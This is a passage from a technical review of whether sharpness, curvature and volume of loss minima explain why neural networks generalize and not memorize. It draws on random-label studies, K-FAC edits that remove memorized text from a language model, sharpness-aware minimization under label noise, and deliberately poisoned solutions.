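It also shows that these networks have enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks able to represent only simple functions would have a high training error on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of outputs on n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. Training on the true labels could therefore also end at a memorizing solution, so something other than limited capacity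 must explain why it usually doesn't.

### Early measurements of sharpness and weight size

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether sharpness could explain generalization. They trained a VGG image network on parts of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels until it made no training errors. They then measured worst-case sharpness, allowing each weight w to change by up to 0.0005(|w| + 1).

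Networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels in some cases and flatter in others. Neyshabur and colleagues say the flatter cases occurred in smaller networks, but their caption describes one network trained on subsets of the data. Either way, raw worst-case sharpness did not reliably identify the memorizing network.

Weight size separated the two groups better. Neyshabur and colleagues computed four measures of weight size and divided each by the margin, which is how far the correct label's score exceeds the next-highest score. Without this division, weight size would mostly reflect when training stopped, because training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the outputs. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew.

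A theorem explains why sharpness and weight size have to be considered together. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. A PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of such a noisy network on new data, then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

error on new data ≤ training error + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m]

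Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and expected sharpness is the average rise in training error that the noise causes. More noise shrinks the last term but usually raises expected sharpness.

With ten classes of random labels, every network has a 90% error rate on new examples, because those labels are random too. So if the training error is zero, expected sharpness and the bound's last term must add up to at least 0.9. A memorizing network can do this by being sharp or by having weights that are large relative to the noise, so the bound doesn't require it to be sharp at every noise level.

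For an expected sharpness of 0.05, the last term must be at least 0.85, so ‖w‖²/(2σ²) must be at least about 0.045m. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of random labels. Consistent with this, Neyshabur and colleagues found that at a fixed expected sharpness such as 0.05, networks trained on random labels had larger weights relative to the noise, and the difference grew with the size of the training set.

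However, the theoretical minimum is very low. For 50,000 examples, the weight vector only has to be about 67σ long. In a network with 1,649,402 weights, the noise vector would typically be about 1,284σ long, or 19 times as long. The bound therefore can't explain the size of any measured difference in sharpness.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy searched for noise distributions that make the same kind of bound as tight as possible. They obtained bounds below 100% error for networks with millions of weights and far fewer training examples. With ten classes of random labels, the true error is 90%, so the bound must be at least 90%, except with the small probability δ that it fails.

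*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes the comparison by Neyshabur and colleagues as primarily qualitative. It also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues of over 10,000 trained models, in which two measures that combined sharpness with weight size had rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 with generalization. A measure can therefore distinguish networks trained on random labels from those trained on true labels and still only weakly predict how well other networks generalize.

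In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues counted critical samples, which are images with a nearby point where the network predicts a different class. Networks trained on random labels or random images had many more of them than networks trained on real data. This suggests that memorizing networks have more complicated decision boundaries that pass closer to the examples. Critical samples measure sensitivity to changes in the image, so the result doesn't show whether memorizing networks are also more sensitive to changes in their weights.

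### Measures that rescaling does not affect

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used two measures that don't change under rescaling, so that rescaling symmetry wouldn't distort the comparison.

The Fisher–Rao norm measures how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor. It depends on the product of each weight and the loss gradient for that weight. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, and the product stays the same.

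Relative flatness looks at the final layer of the network:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · trace(H_s,s′)

The sum runs over all pairs of classes s and s′. w_s is the set of final-layer weights for class s, ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the inner product of the weights for classes s and s′, and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. If the final-layer weights grow tenfold and their inputs shrink tenfold, the inner products grow by a factor of 100 and the second derivatives shrink by the same factor. A higher relative flatness means a sharper solution, despite the name.

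In the first experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three-layer networks to classify 100 points on two concentric circles, with 50 points in each class. They raised the probability that a point receives a random label from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and trained 100 networks at each level from the same 100 initializations. If a random label is equally likely to name either class, about 45 of the 100 labels are wrong at the highest level. At the levels in between, most labels still match the circles and the rest are exceptions.

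All the networks fitted their training labels perfectly. With true labels, the boundary was wide and the networks made no test errors. As more labels were randomized, the boundary became tighter and more irregular, and test accuracy generally fell. The networks trained on randomized labels were substantially sharper by both measures.

Another experiment kept the true labels but moved the circles closer together. Sharpness rose again, although every network still classified every test point correctly. Random labels increased sharpness much more, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness. A tight boundary can therefore make a network sharper without memorization, and random labels produce especially tight boundaries.

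In the first experiment, the networks with true labels trained for only 300 passes through the data, while those with randomized labels trained for 20,000. In describing this experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues also don't specify whether they measured sharpness on the randomized labels or the true ones. Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows that this choice matters a great deal for the Fisher–Rao norm.

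### The same test on CIFAR-10

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels randomized. All the networks had the same training settings and reached 100% accuracy on their own labels. The table gives averages over five runs. The third column is the average change in loss after a small perturbation of the weights, scaled by a constant.

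| Random labels | Training loss | Loss change under perturbation | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000100 | 0.0000134 | 0.031 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 0.000104 | 0.259 | 107.8 | 38.6 |
| 40% | 0.000107 | 0.418 | 160.7 | 42.1 |
| 60% | 0.000109 | 0.893 | 203.8 | 45.0 |
| 80% | 0.000111 | 0.498 | 242.2 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 0.000109 | 0.345 | 283.2 | 47.1 |

The Fisher–Rao norm rises about 9,000-fold, but most of this increase probably doesn't reflect sharper minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured every network on the true labels. A network that has fitted entirely random labels gets about 90% of the true labels wrong, so it is not at a minimum of the true-label loss but at a point where the gradient is large, and the Fisher–Rao norm depends on the gradient. The loss change under perturbation has the same problem, and it peaks at 60% random labels rather than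 at 100%.

Relative flatness doesn't have this problem. With the standard loss for classifiers, the second derivatives for the final layer depend on the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, not on the labels. Relative flatness is therefore the same on the true labels as on the random labels the network was trained to fit. For this measure, the experiment in effect compares each network on the loss it was trained on, with equal training time.

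By this measure, the network trained on entirely random labels is about 40% sharper. Its training loss is also 9% higher, which may explain a small part of the difference, since the curvature at a well-fitted example is roughly proportional to its remaining loss. Adjusting for this leaves an increase of about 28%. This is the cleanest figure from these experiments, but it covers only the final layer of one architecture on one dataset.

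It is also a ratio of curvatures, and we can't convert it into a ratio of volumes without knowing the width of the low-loss region in all the other directions, which relative flatness doesn't measure.

### Memorizing networks disagree about new images

Networks trained on random labels also differ more from one another. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, changing only the starting weights. They did the same with the true labels and with images made of random pixels.

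The 20 networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on test images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different starting points, their predictions for a test image were spread uniformly over the ten classes. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed even more.

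Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found a similar contrast with a different test. They generated images that one network strongly assigned to a class, then checked how other networks responded. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically even when their architectures differed, while those trained on random labels responded differently even when only their starting weights had changed.

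This disagreement complicates the argument from volume because it suggests that very many different memorizing solutions exist, and their volumes add up. For example, there are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten classes to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If memorizing networks could produce even 10^5,000 of these assignments, the solutions that produce each one could occupy 10^5,000 times less volume than the intended rule, and their total volume would still match it.

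The weight matrices may also differ in rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. A layer that stores many unrelated examples might need a higher rank. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracks the singular values of weight matrices during training, including training on random labels. These values show how many directions a matrix uses strongly. Yunis connects their behaviour to memorization and to the delayed generalization of grokking.

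### From random labels back to true ones

All of these comparisons measure each network's sharpness on its own loss, so they are relevant to the argument about loopholes only if memorizing true labels produces about the same geometry as memorizing random ones.

That assumption is plausible because a lookup table can store "duck" next to a picture as easily as "cow". A network that treated each picture separately might therefore look the same whichever labels it stored.

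But networks don't treat pictures entirely separately. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same duck. With random labels, one may be labeled "duck" and the other "cow", and the network has to fit a decision boundary between them. A network that memorizes the true labels never has to separate the two. The experiment with the circles suggests that tight boundaries raise sharpness by themselves, so solutions that fit random labels are probably sharper than solutions that memorize true labels.

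Zhang and colleagues point out that all the optimal solutions of a linear model have the same curvature. If the loss is the squared error, that curvature depends only on the images, so the Hessian is identical for true and random labels. The model can therefore generalize well when trained on true labels and fail when trained on random ones, without any difference in sharpness.

Networks trained on random labels also differ from those trained on true labels in training time and weight size. Attri and Guth fitted a formula for the number of passes through the training data a network needs to reach 95% training accuracy. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, the formula gives about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones. In the circles experiment, the networks with random labels were trained for 67 times as many passes as the others.

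Extra training can raise or lower sharpness. Once a network fits every label, further training makes it more confident, which lowers both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. A longer run could therefore hide part of the sharpness that random labels cause. But it also lets the weights grow and move further from their starting point, which could change the geometry in other ways. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the true-label networks for as long as the random-label ones and compare the two groups at the same remaining loss. The CIFAR-10 experiment comes close to this, and its difference in relative flatness is modest.

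Large weights aren't a reliable sign of memorizing either. In one of the linear models that Zhang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, a preprocessing step increased the length of the weight vector from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Similarly, Mason-Williams and colleagues report that their regularized networks were often both sharper and more accurate.

The random-label experiments therefore support the claim that networks trained on random labels often reach sharper minima, and have larger weights relative to their margins, than networks trained on labels that follow a rule. They don't show that training on true labels avoids memorizing solutions because those solutions are sharp.

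Experiments with random labels can't test that second claim, because the labels follow no intended rule that training could favor over memorizing. With no intended solutions, even sampling solutions by volume would always give a memorizing one, however small the memorizing regions are.

The experiments rule out one strong form of protection against memorization, in which memorizing solutions are too sharp for ordinary training to reach. Gu and Tresp trained the same network on true and on random labels with the same constant step size, and it reached 100% training accuracy on both.

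## Networks that learn a rule and memorize the exceptions

In most real training sets, most labels follow a rule, but some are wrong, and some correct labels belong to examples too unusual for the rule to cover. A network can fit such data by learning the rule and memorizing the exceptions. With the duck pictures, it might recognize nearly every duck by its shape and separately memorize one swan mislabeled "duck".

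Unlike randomly labeled data, this data contains an intended rule that training could favor. But a network that follows only the rule gets the exceptions wrong, so its training loss isn't close to zero. Sharpness could prevent memorization here only by keeping the network from fitting part of the training data.

Fitting the exceptions can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose 10% of the examples have labels drawn at random from 1,000 classes. A network that has learned only the rule minimizes its loss by giving each wrong class a probability of about 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, so each mislabeled example adds −ln(0.0001) ≈ 9.2 to the summed loss. Memorizing one such example makes a network up to 10,000 times more probable in the posterior distribution that Scherlis and Belrose use to describe sampling by volume. Memorization would therefore be the less likely outcome only if it reduced volume by a factor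 of more than about 10,000 per exception.

### Curvature around a single example

To find out which examples a network has memorized, researchers can train it with and without each one. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, use a score that Feldman proposed in 2019:

memorization of example i = P(correct label | trained with i) − P(correct label | trained without i)

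"Correct" here means matching the training label, even if that label is wrong. A score near 1 means the network fits the example only because the example was in its training set. Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of models to compute these scores.

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) proposed a substitute that needs only one training run. They change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, up or down at random, and measure how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changes. A large change in the gradient means the loss is sharply curved around that image. They average the result over ten random changes and over all passes through the training data.

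To test the method, they gave a small share of images wrong labels and trained the network until it fitted those labels. They then computed the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen clean one. On CIFAR-10, this probability was 97.4% with 1% of the labels wrong and 92.9% with 10% wrong. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 90.9% and 84.3%.

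Their curvature scores also had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than correlations of the same size would be, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although the baseline is lower for skewed scores like these.

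High curvature seems to depend on conflicts between labels as well as on memorization. When Garg and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Duplicates that shared a label didn't have unusually high curvature. This supports the suspicion that conflicting labels on near-identical images cause part of the extra sharpness under random labels.

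Curvature also changes during training. In the CIFAR-100 network, the average curvature around training images rose until overfitting began, then fell as the network's predictions grew more confident. Curvature around the most memorized images stayed above the average throughout, but a network can still end training with low curvature around examples it has memorized.

Ravikumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the memorization score:

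|memorization of i| ≤ (expected curvature around i) / L + c

L is the largest possible loss, and the curvature is for networks trained without example i. The constant c depends on the training method and the model, not on the example. The score can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if c is below 1. But one part of c is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ is the allowed gap between the loss on training data and on new data. With 50,000 examples, that part alone is below 1 only if γ is less than about five millionths of L.

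The experiments therefore support the link better than the theorem does. Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 groups by memorization score and plotted each group's average score against the highest curvature among its images. The relation was close to linear on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but weaker at the extremes. Using the highest value in each group hides how much curvature varies among equally memorized images.

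The link between curvature and memorization can also hold for a whole model but fail for single examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by gradually removing noise. During training, the average curvature around training images rose along with the share of generated images that copied the training set. But once copying was widespread, an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

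All these studies perturb the input, whereas sharpness concerns the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, cite the work of Garg and Ravikumar as evidence that memorized examples are sharp, and consider this difference unimportant for that point. In the first layer the two are directly connected. If that layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, then

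(W + ΔW)x = W(x + δ) when ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

Any small change δ to the pixels therefore has the same effect on that example as some change ΔW to the weights. If the loss curves sharply as the pixels change, it also curves along some direction in the weights, by an amount that depends on their scale. The reverse need not hold, because the weights of later layers can add curvature of their own.

### Curvature averaged over the data

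A memorized example can be sharp by itself and still leave the training loss nearly flat. The training loss is an average over n examples, so its curvature along a direction v in parameter space is the average of the curvatures for the separate examples:

vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ vᵀHᵢv

Suppose there are 100,000 examples. Moving the weights along a private direction affects only one memorized example, for which the curvature is 100. Moving them along a shared direction affects every example, each with a curvature of 1.

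| | Private direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for the memorized example | 100 | 1 |
| Curvature for every other example | 0 | 1 |
| Average curvature | 0.001 | 1 |
| Rise in the memorized example's loss after a step of 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Rise in the training loss after a step of 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

The private direction is 100 times as sharp for the memorized example but 1,000 times flatter when averaged across examples. According to Merullo and colleagues, their results arise because the sharp directions of different memorized examples point different ways and nearly vanish in the average, while the directions that implement a shared rule add up.

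Overall sharpness can therefore be a very poor way to detect memorization. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian comes from the shared direction and would be the same if the network had memorized nothing. The average rise in loss under random noise depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, so memorization increases it, but only slightly. If the network has memorized 10,000 examples, each with its own private direction of curvature 0.001, they add 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to that sum. Ten shared directions would add as much, so a network that has learned a richer rule could look just as sharp as one that has memorized 10% of its data.

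The same memories can have a much larger effect on volume, because volume depends on the product of the widths rather than on their sum. Suppose memorizing each example raises the average curvature in its private direction from 0.0001 to 0.001. The low-loss region then becomes narrower in that direction by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Over 10,000 examples, this reduces the volume by a factor of 10^5,000.

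Even so, a factor of 3.2 per example is far too small to outweigh the factor of up to 10,000 that a network gains under sampling by volume when it fits a mislabeled example. The reduction in volume also depends on the tolerance. If forgetting one example raises its loss by 10, a region with a tolerance of 0.001 includes networks that have completely forgotten ten examples.

### How K-FAC approximates average curvature

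Merullo and colleagues looked for this pattern in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Computing their full Hessians is impractical. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10^12 entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces those entries with two matrices of a million entries each:

1. Run a sample of data through the network and record the activations a, the numbers that enter the weight matrix.
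2. Draw a label for each example from the network's own predicted probabilities, and record the gradient g of the resulting loss at the matrix's output.
3. Average the products to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
4. Combine them as F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by the whole of A.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which equals the expected Hessian when the labels come from the network's own predictions, so the method needs no true labels. Each eigenvector u of G, with eigenvalue λ, combines with each eigenvector v of A, with eigenvalue μ, to give a direction uvᵀ in the space of the weight matrix with approximate curvature λμ. Merullo and colleagues sort these directions from most to least curved.

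K-FAC can exaggerate how flat a private direction is, because it averages activations and gradients separately. If only one example in n uses a particular pair of activation and gradient directions, the true average divides the pair's curvature by n, but K-FAC divides it by n twice. K-FAC would give the private direction in the table a value of 0.00000001 instead of 0.001. The direction would still be near the bottom of the ranking, but the gap to the shared direction would look 100,000 times larger than it is.

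The estimate also depends on which training examples are sampled. For the image model, Merullo and colleagues used 10,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so the sample probably left out most of the images the network had memorized. A direction can therefore rank as flat just because the network hardly uses it on the sampled images.

### Memorized data in an image model and a language model

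Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes, with random labels on 10% of the training images. It scored 68.7% on validation images, compared with 77.2% for the same model trained without label noise. The noisy labels therefore made the learned rule less accurate, as well as adding exceptions to it.

For text, they used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters and openly available training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 64 tokens (words or parts of words), reproduced the next 48 exactly. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company behind the research, reports that Llama 3.1 70B can recite far more, generating a whole Harry Potter book almost verbatim from its opening words.

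Merullo and colleagues then compared how strongly memorized and ordinary ("clean") data activate directions at different points in the K-FAC curvature ranking. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest 50% of directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the most curved 10% responded 26% more strongly to clean text. In the last layer of the vision transformer, the most curved 10% responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones.

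The image result is the cleaner comparison because the images that got random labels were chosen at random. The text OLMo-2 memorized includes a lot of web boilerplate, such as HTML instructions and form messages, which might activate the model differently even if it had not memorized them.

These measurements support the claim that memorized data relies more on directions that are flat on average. Merullo and colleagues did not measure sharpness for individual examples, and took that part of the contrast from the earlier work.

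### Removing the flat directions

If flat directions mainly serve memorization, removing them should make a network forget its memorized data but keep the rule. Merullo and colleagues wrote each chosen weight matrix as a sum of K-FAC directions. They kept just enough of the most curved directions to account for a set share of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. The share was 75% in two layers of the vision transformer and 60% in three layers of OLMo-2.

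After the edit, the vision transformer reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of those same images, up from 10.5%, and its validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a rule that covered most of the mislabeled images, and the memorized labels had been overriding it.

Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with two alternatives on OLMo-2 7B. Singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the directions that a weight matrix uses least, without measuring curvature. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

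| Method | Web passages recited exactly (%) | Historical quotes recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

SVD did about as well as K-FAC here, so the result doesn't show that curvature is needed to find the weights behind recitation. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer, where SVD restored the true label for 58.9% of the mislabeled images. It also had a clearer advantage in the smaller OLMo-2 model, which recited 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

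The K-FAC edit also damaged abilities that designers want. The table gives scores for OLMo-2 7B in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | Mathematics questions | 23.4 | 15.8 |
| PopQA | Facts recalled from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA | Facts recalled from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA-Open | The same kind of facts, with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 |
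| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Its recall of facts worsened most for rare kinds. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

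Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized arithmetic problems or used a precise procedure that few other tasks share. If it used such a procedure, an intended rule occupies flat directions too. Low average curvature would then indicate anything the network rarely uses, including useful skills, so a flat direction would not be enough to identify memorization.

### Sharpness-aware minimization under label noise

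If networks avoid memorizing wrong labels partly because the solutions that memorize them are sharp, a training method that favors flat solutions should resist label noise better. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is such a method. In each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

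*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM and reported CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 95.1%, 93.4%, 90.5% and 77.9% with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels randomly changed. Later results are similar on CIFAR-10 but less consistent elsewhere. In *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), SGD's accuracy fell to 28.91% on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, while SAM's stayed above 70%. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise level, SAM did worse than SGD.

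Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, asked whether flatness causes the improvement. They started from the gradient for a single example with label t, which is +1 or −1:

−∇ℓ = t · σ(−t f) · ∇f

Here f is the network's output, and σ(−t f) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. This confidence factor scales the example's contribution to the update. The other factor, ∇f, is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

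In a linear model, ∇f is simply the input, so SAM can change only the confidence factor. Write z for t f, which is large when the model fits the example well. SAM then multiplies the example's weight in the update by

(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z−C))

where C is ρ times the length of the input. With C = 1, an example that the model fits well (z = 4) counts about 2.6 times as much as before, and a badly fitted one (z = −4) only 1.01 times as much. Training usually fits correctly labeled examples first, so this reweighting keeps them influential for longer and delays the fitting of wrong labels.

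In deep networks, SAM also changes ∇f. To separate the two effects, Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and applied SAM's perturbation to one factor at a time. The table gives the best test accuracy each method reached during training.

| Method | Best test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48 |
| SAM on the confidence factor only | 54.13 |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8 |
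| SAM on ∇f only | 69.17 |
| Full SAM | 69.47 |

Nearly all of SAM's benefit came from perturbing ∇f, so the reweighting that explains the linear case contributes little here. Baek and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, this perturbation acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs. Adding such a penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage in ResNet-18. They suggest that smaller outputs keep the loss on correctly labeled examples from vanishing, so these examples continue to influence the updates.

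*SASSHA* (2025) describes a method that was more accurate than SAM on noisy CIFAR-100 labels. It attributes SAM's robustness to the greater importance SAM gives to clean data, citing Baek and colleagues. Their experiment supports that explanation in deep networks only in this indirect form.

Baek and colleagues argue that the flatness of the final solution can't explain the improvement, because test accuracy peaks long before the training loss converges. Lower sharpness earlier in training may still play a part, especially since the factor that matters is how sensitive the output is to the weights.

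SAM's gains also depend on perturbing the weights separately for each example. A version that computes one perturbation for the whole batch is closer to reducing average sharpness, but Baek and colleagues report that it beats SGD only when batches are small. This is consistent with each memorized example depending on its own directions in weight space, because one such example has little influence on a perturbation computed from a large batch.

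In these experiments, SAM delays the memorization of wrong labels but does not prevent it. The networks fit more of the clean examples before they begin to fit the mislabeled ones, and test accuracy then falls from its peak. To benefit, designers have to stop training near that peak, and they need some examples with trusted labels to find it.

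## Bad solutions to the same training data

Random or partly wrong labels force a network to memorize, because no rule predicts them. Comparing good and bad minima of the same loss function requires a network that fits correctly labeled data but fails on new examples. Ordinary training rarely produces such a network, so researchers have to build one.

### Building a poisoned solution

Wu and colleagues built early examples of bad solutions by adding an "attack set" of deliberately mislabeled images to the training data. They minimized the training loss plus γ times the loss on the attack set. In one experiment, a network with 3,781 parameters learned the first 512 MNIST training images, and the remaining training images formed the attack set. The resulting solutions classified all 512 images correctly, but their largest Hessian eigenvalues were much larger than those of good solutions.

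Wu and colleagues used the product of the largest eigenvalues as a rough estimate of the inverse of the volume. This estimate could not rank solutions with similar test accuracy. It also depends on how the scale of the weights is distributed between layers. They argue that this matters little in practice because training starts near zero and the learned weights stay small. But a network trained on poisoned data has more to fit, and its weights may end up further from zero, so the argument is weakest for the bad solutions.

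Huang and colleagues used a similar loss with two terms:

L(θ) = −((1 − β)/m) Σ log p_θ(x, y) − (β/q) Σ log(1 − p_θ(x, y))

The first sum is the ordinary training loss over the m training examples, scaled by 1 − β. The second sum is over q examples in a poisoning set from the same source. In both sums, y is the correct label. If the network gives the correct label of a poisoning image a probability of 0.99, that image adds −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6 to the second sum. If the probability is 0.01, the image adds about 0.01, so the second term is small when the network gets the poisoning images wrong.

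The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a poisoning set that does not overlap with the training set.
2. Choose the poison factor β, which is the share of each training batch that comes from the poisoning set.
3. Run gradient descent on the combined loss until both terms are close to zero.
4. Drop the second term, and compare the network with a normally trained one on the ordinary training loss.

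A higher β generally gives lower test accuracy, so the method produces a range of solutions from good to bad.

No simple rule can satisfy both terms, because the two sets come from the same source and nothing in an image shows which set it belongs to. The network has to store at least some examples individually, so a poisoned solution is a memorizing solution that also stores mistakes.

### Spirals and house numbers

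The simplest test used the swiss roll, a set of red and blue points wound into a spiral. Huang and colleagues trained a six-layer network on it with and without poisoning. The normal network drew a boundary well away from the training points. The poisoned network also classified the training points correctly, but many of them lay on small islands of one colour surrounded by the other, or at the tips of narrow peninsulas.

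The poisoned solution is sharp because of these boundaries. A small change to the weights moves the boundary slightly. Points on small islands are close to the boundary, so they may become misclassified, which raises the training loss. Points far from the boundary keep their predicted labels.

Bad solutions were also easy to reach from the path of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues saved the network every ten passes through the swiss roll data and started poisoned training from each saved copy. Each time, they found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%. Distance alone therefore can't explain why ordinary training misses the bad solutions.

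For a harder problem, they trained two ResNet-18 image networks on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits. SVHN suits the method because it includes about 531,000 extra images that can be used for poisoning. The two networks had the same starting weights and the same training settings apart from β. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the normal network scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. In filter-normalized plots, the poisoned solution was much sharper.

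Guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so the poisoned network kept some of the ordinary rule. It also didn't learn to misclassify new images systematically, or its accuracy would have been close to zero. We would expect this result from a network that stores many wrong answers and is unreliable on other images.

Another experiment shows that the same geometry can lead training away from a good solution. Huang and colleagues arranged red and blue points in two rings that a circle between them could separate. When the gap between the rings was wide, training found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, training drew an irregular boundary that picked out individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. They attribute this to the circle's thin margin, which would make it a sharp solution. If they are right, the bias favors wide margins even when the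 intended rule has a narrow one.

### The gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude

To compare volumes, Huang and colleagues set the loss cutoff at 0.1 and applied their random-direction estimate with 3,000 directions:

V = ω_n E[rⁿ]

They did this for 10 training runs on the swiss roll and 4 on SVHN. The distances r to the edge of the low-loss region shrank as test accuracy fell. On SVHN, the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones.

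Because the longest sampled distance dominates the estimate, that number is less impressive than it looks. If the SVHN network has 269,722 parameters, like the ResNet-18 that the same researchers trained on CIFAR-10, the gap requires only a longest distance 9% greater:

1.09^269,722 ≈ 10^10,000

A small difference in how well the two networks fit the data could produce such a gap. Huang and colleagues matched their networks by training accuracy, which doesn't guarantee equal training loss. Suppose a normal network starts at a loss of 0.001 and a poisoned one at 0.02. If the loss then rises quadratically and equally steeply for both, the poisoned network reaches a loss of 0.1 at a distance about 10% shorter. At this network size, that difference alone would create a gap of more than 12,000 orders of magnitude.

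The estimate also misses most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to explain why. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is a mixture of nearly all the eigenvectors, so the curvature along it is close to the average eigenvalue, but the true volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, half with an eigenvalue of 1 and half with 0.01. The average eigenvalue is 0.505, so nearly every sampled distance is about what it would be if all the eigenvalues were 0.505. The product of the eigenvalues is the same as if they were all 0.1. The true volume is therefore larger than a typical estimate by a factor of

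(0.505/0.1)^500 ≈ 10^352

The estimate is correct on average in theory, but the average depends on directions so rare that a sample of 3,000 will almost never include them. In practice, the method mostly measures average curvature and expresses it as a volume.

Scherlis and Belrose also show that the chance of the estimate exceeding the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound on each network's volume, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. If the estimate misses more volume around poisoned solutions than around normal ones, the real gap is smaller than reported and could even have the opposite sign.

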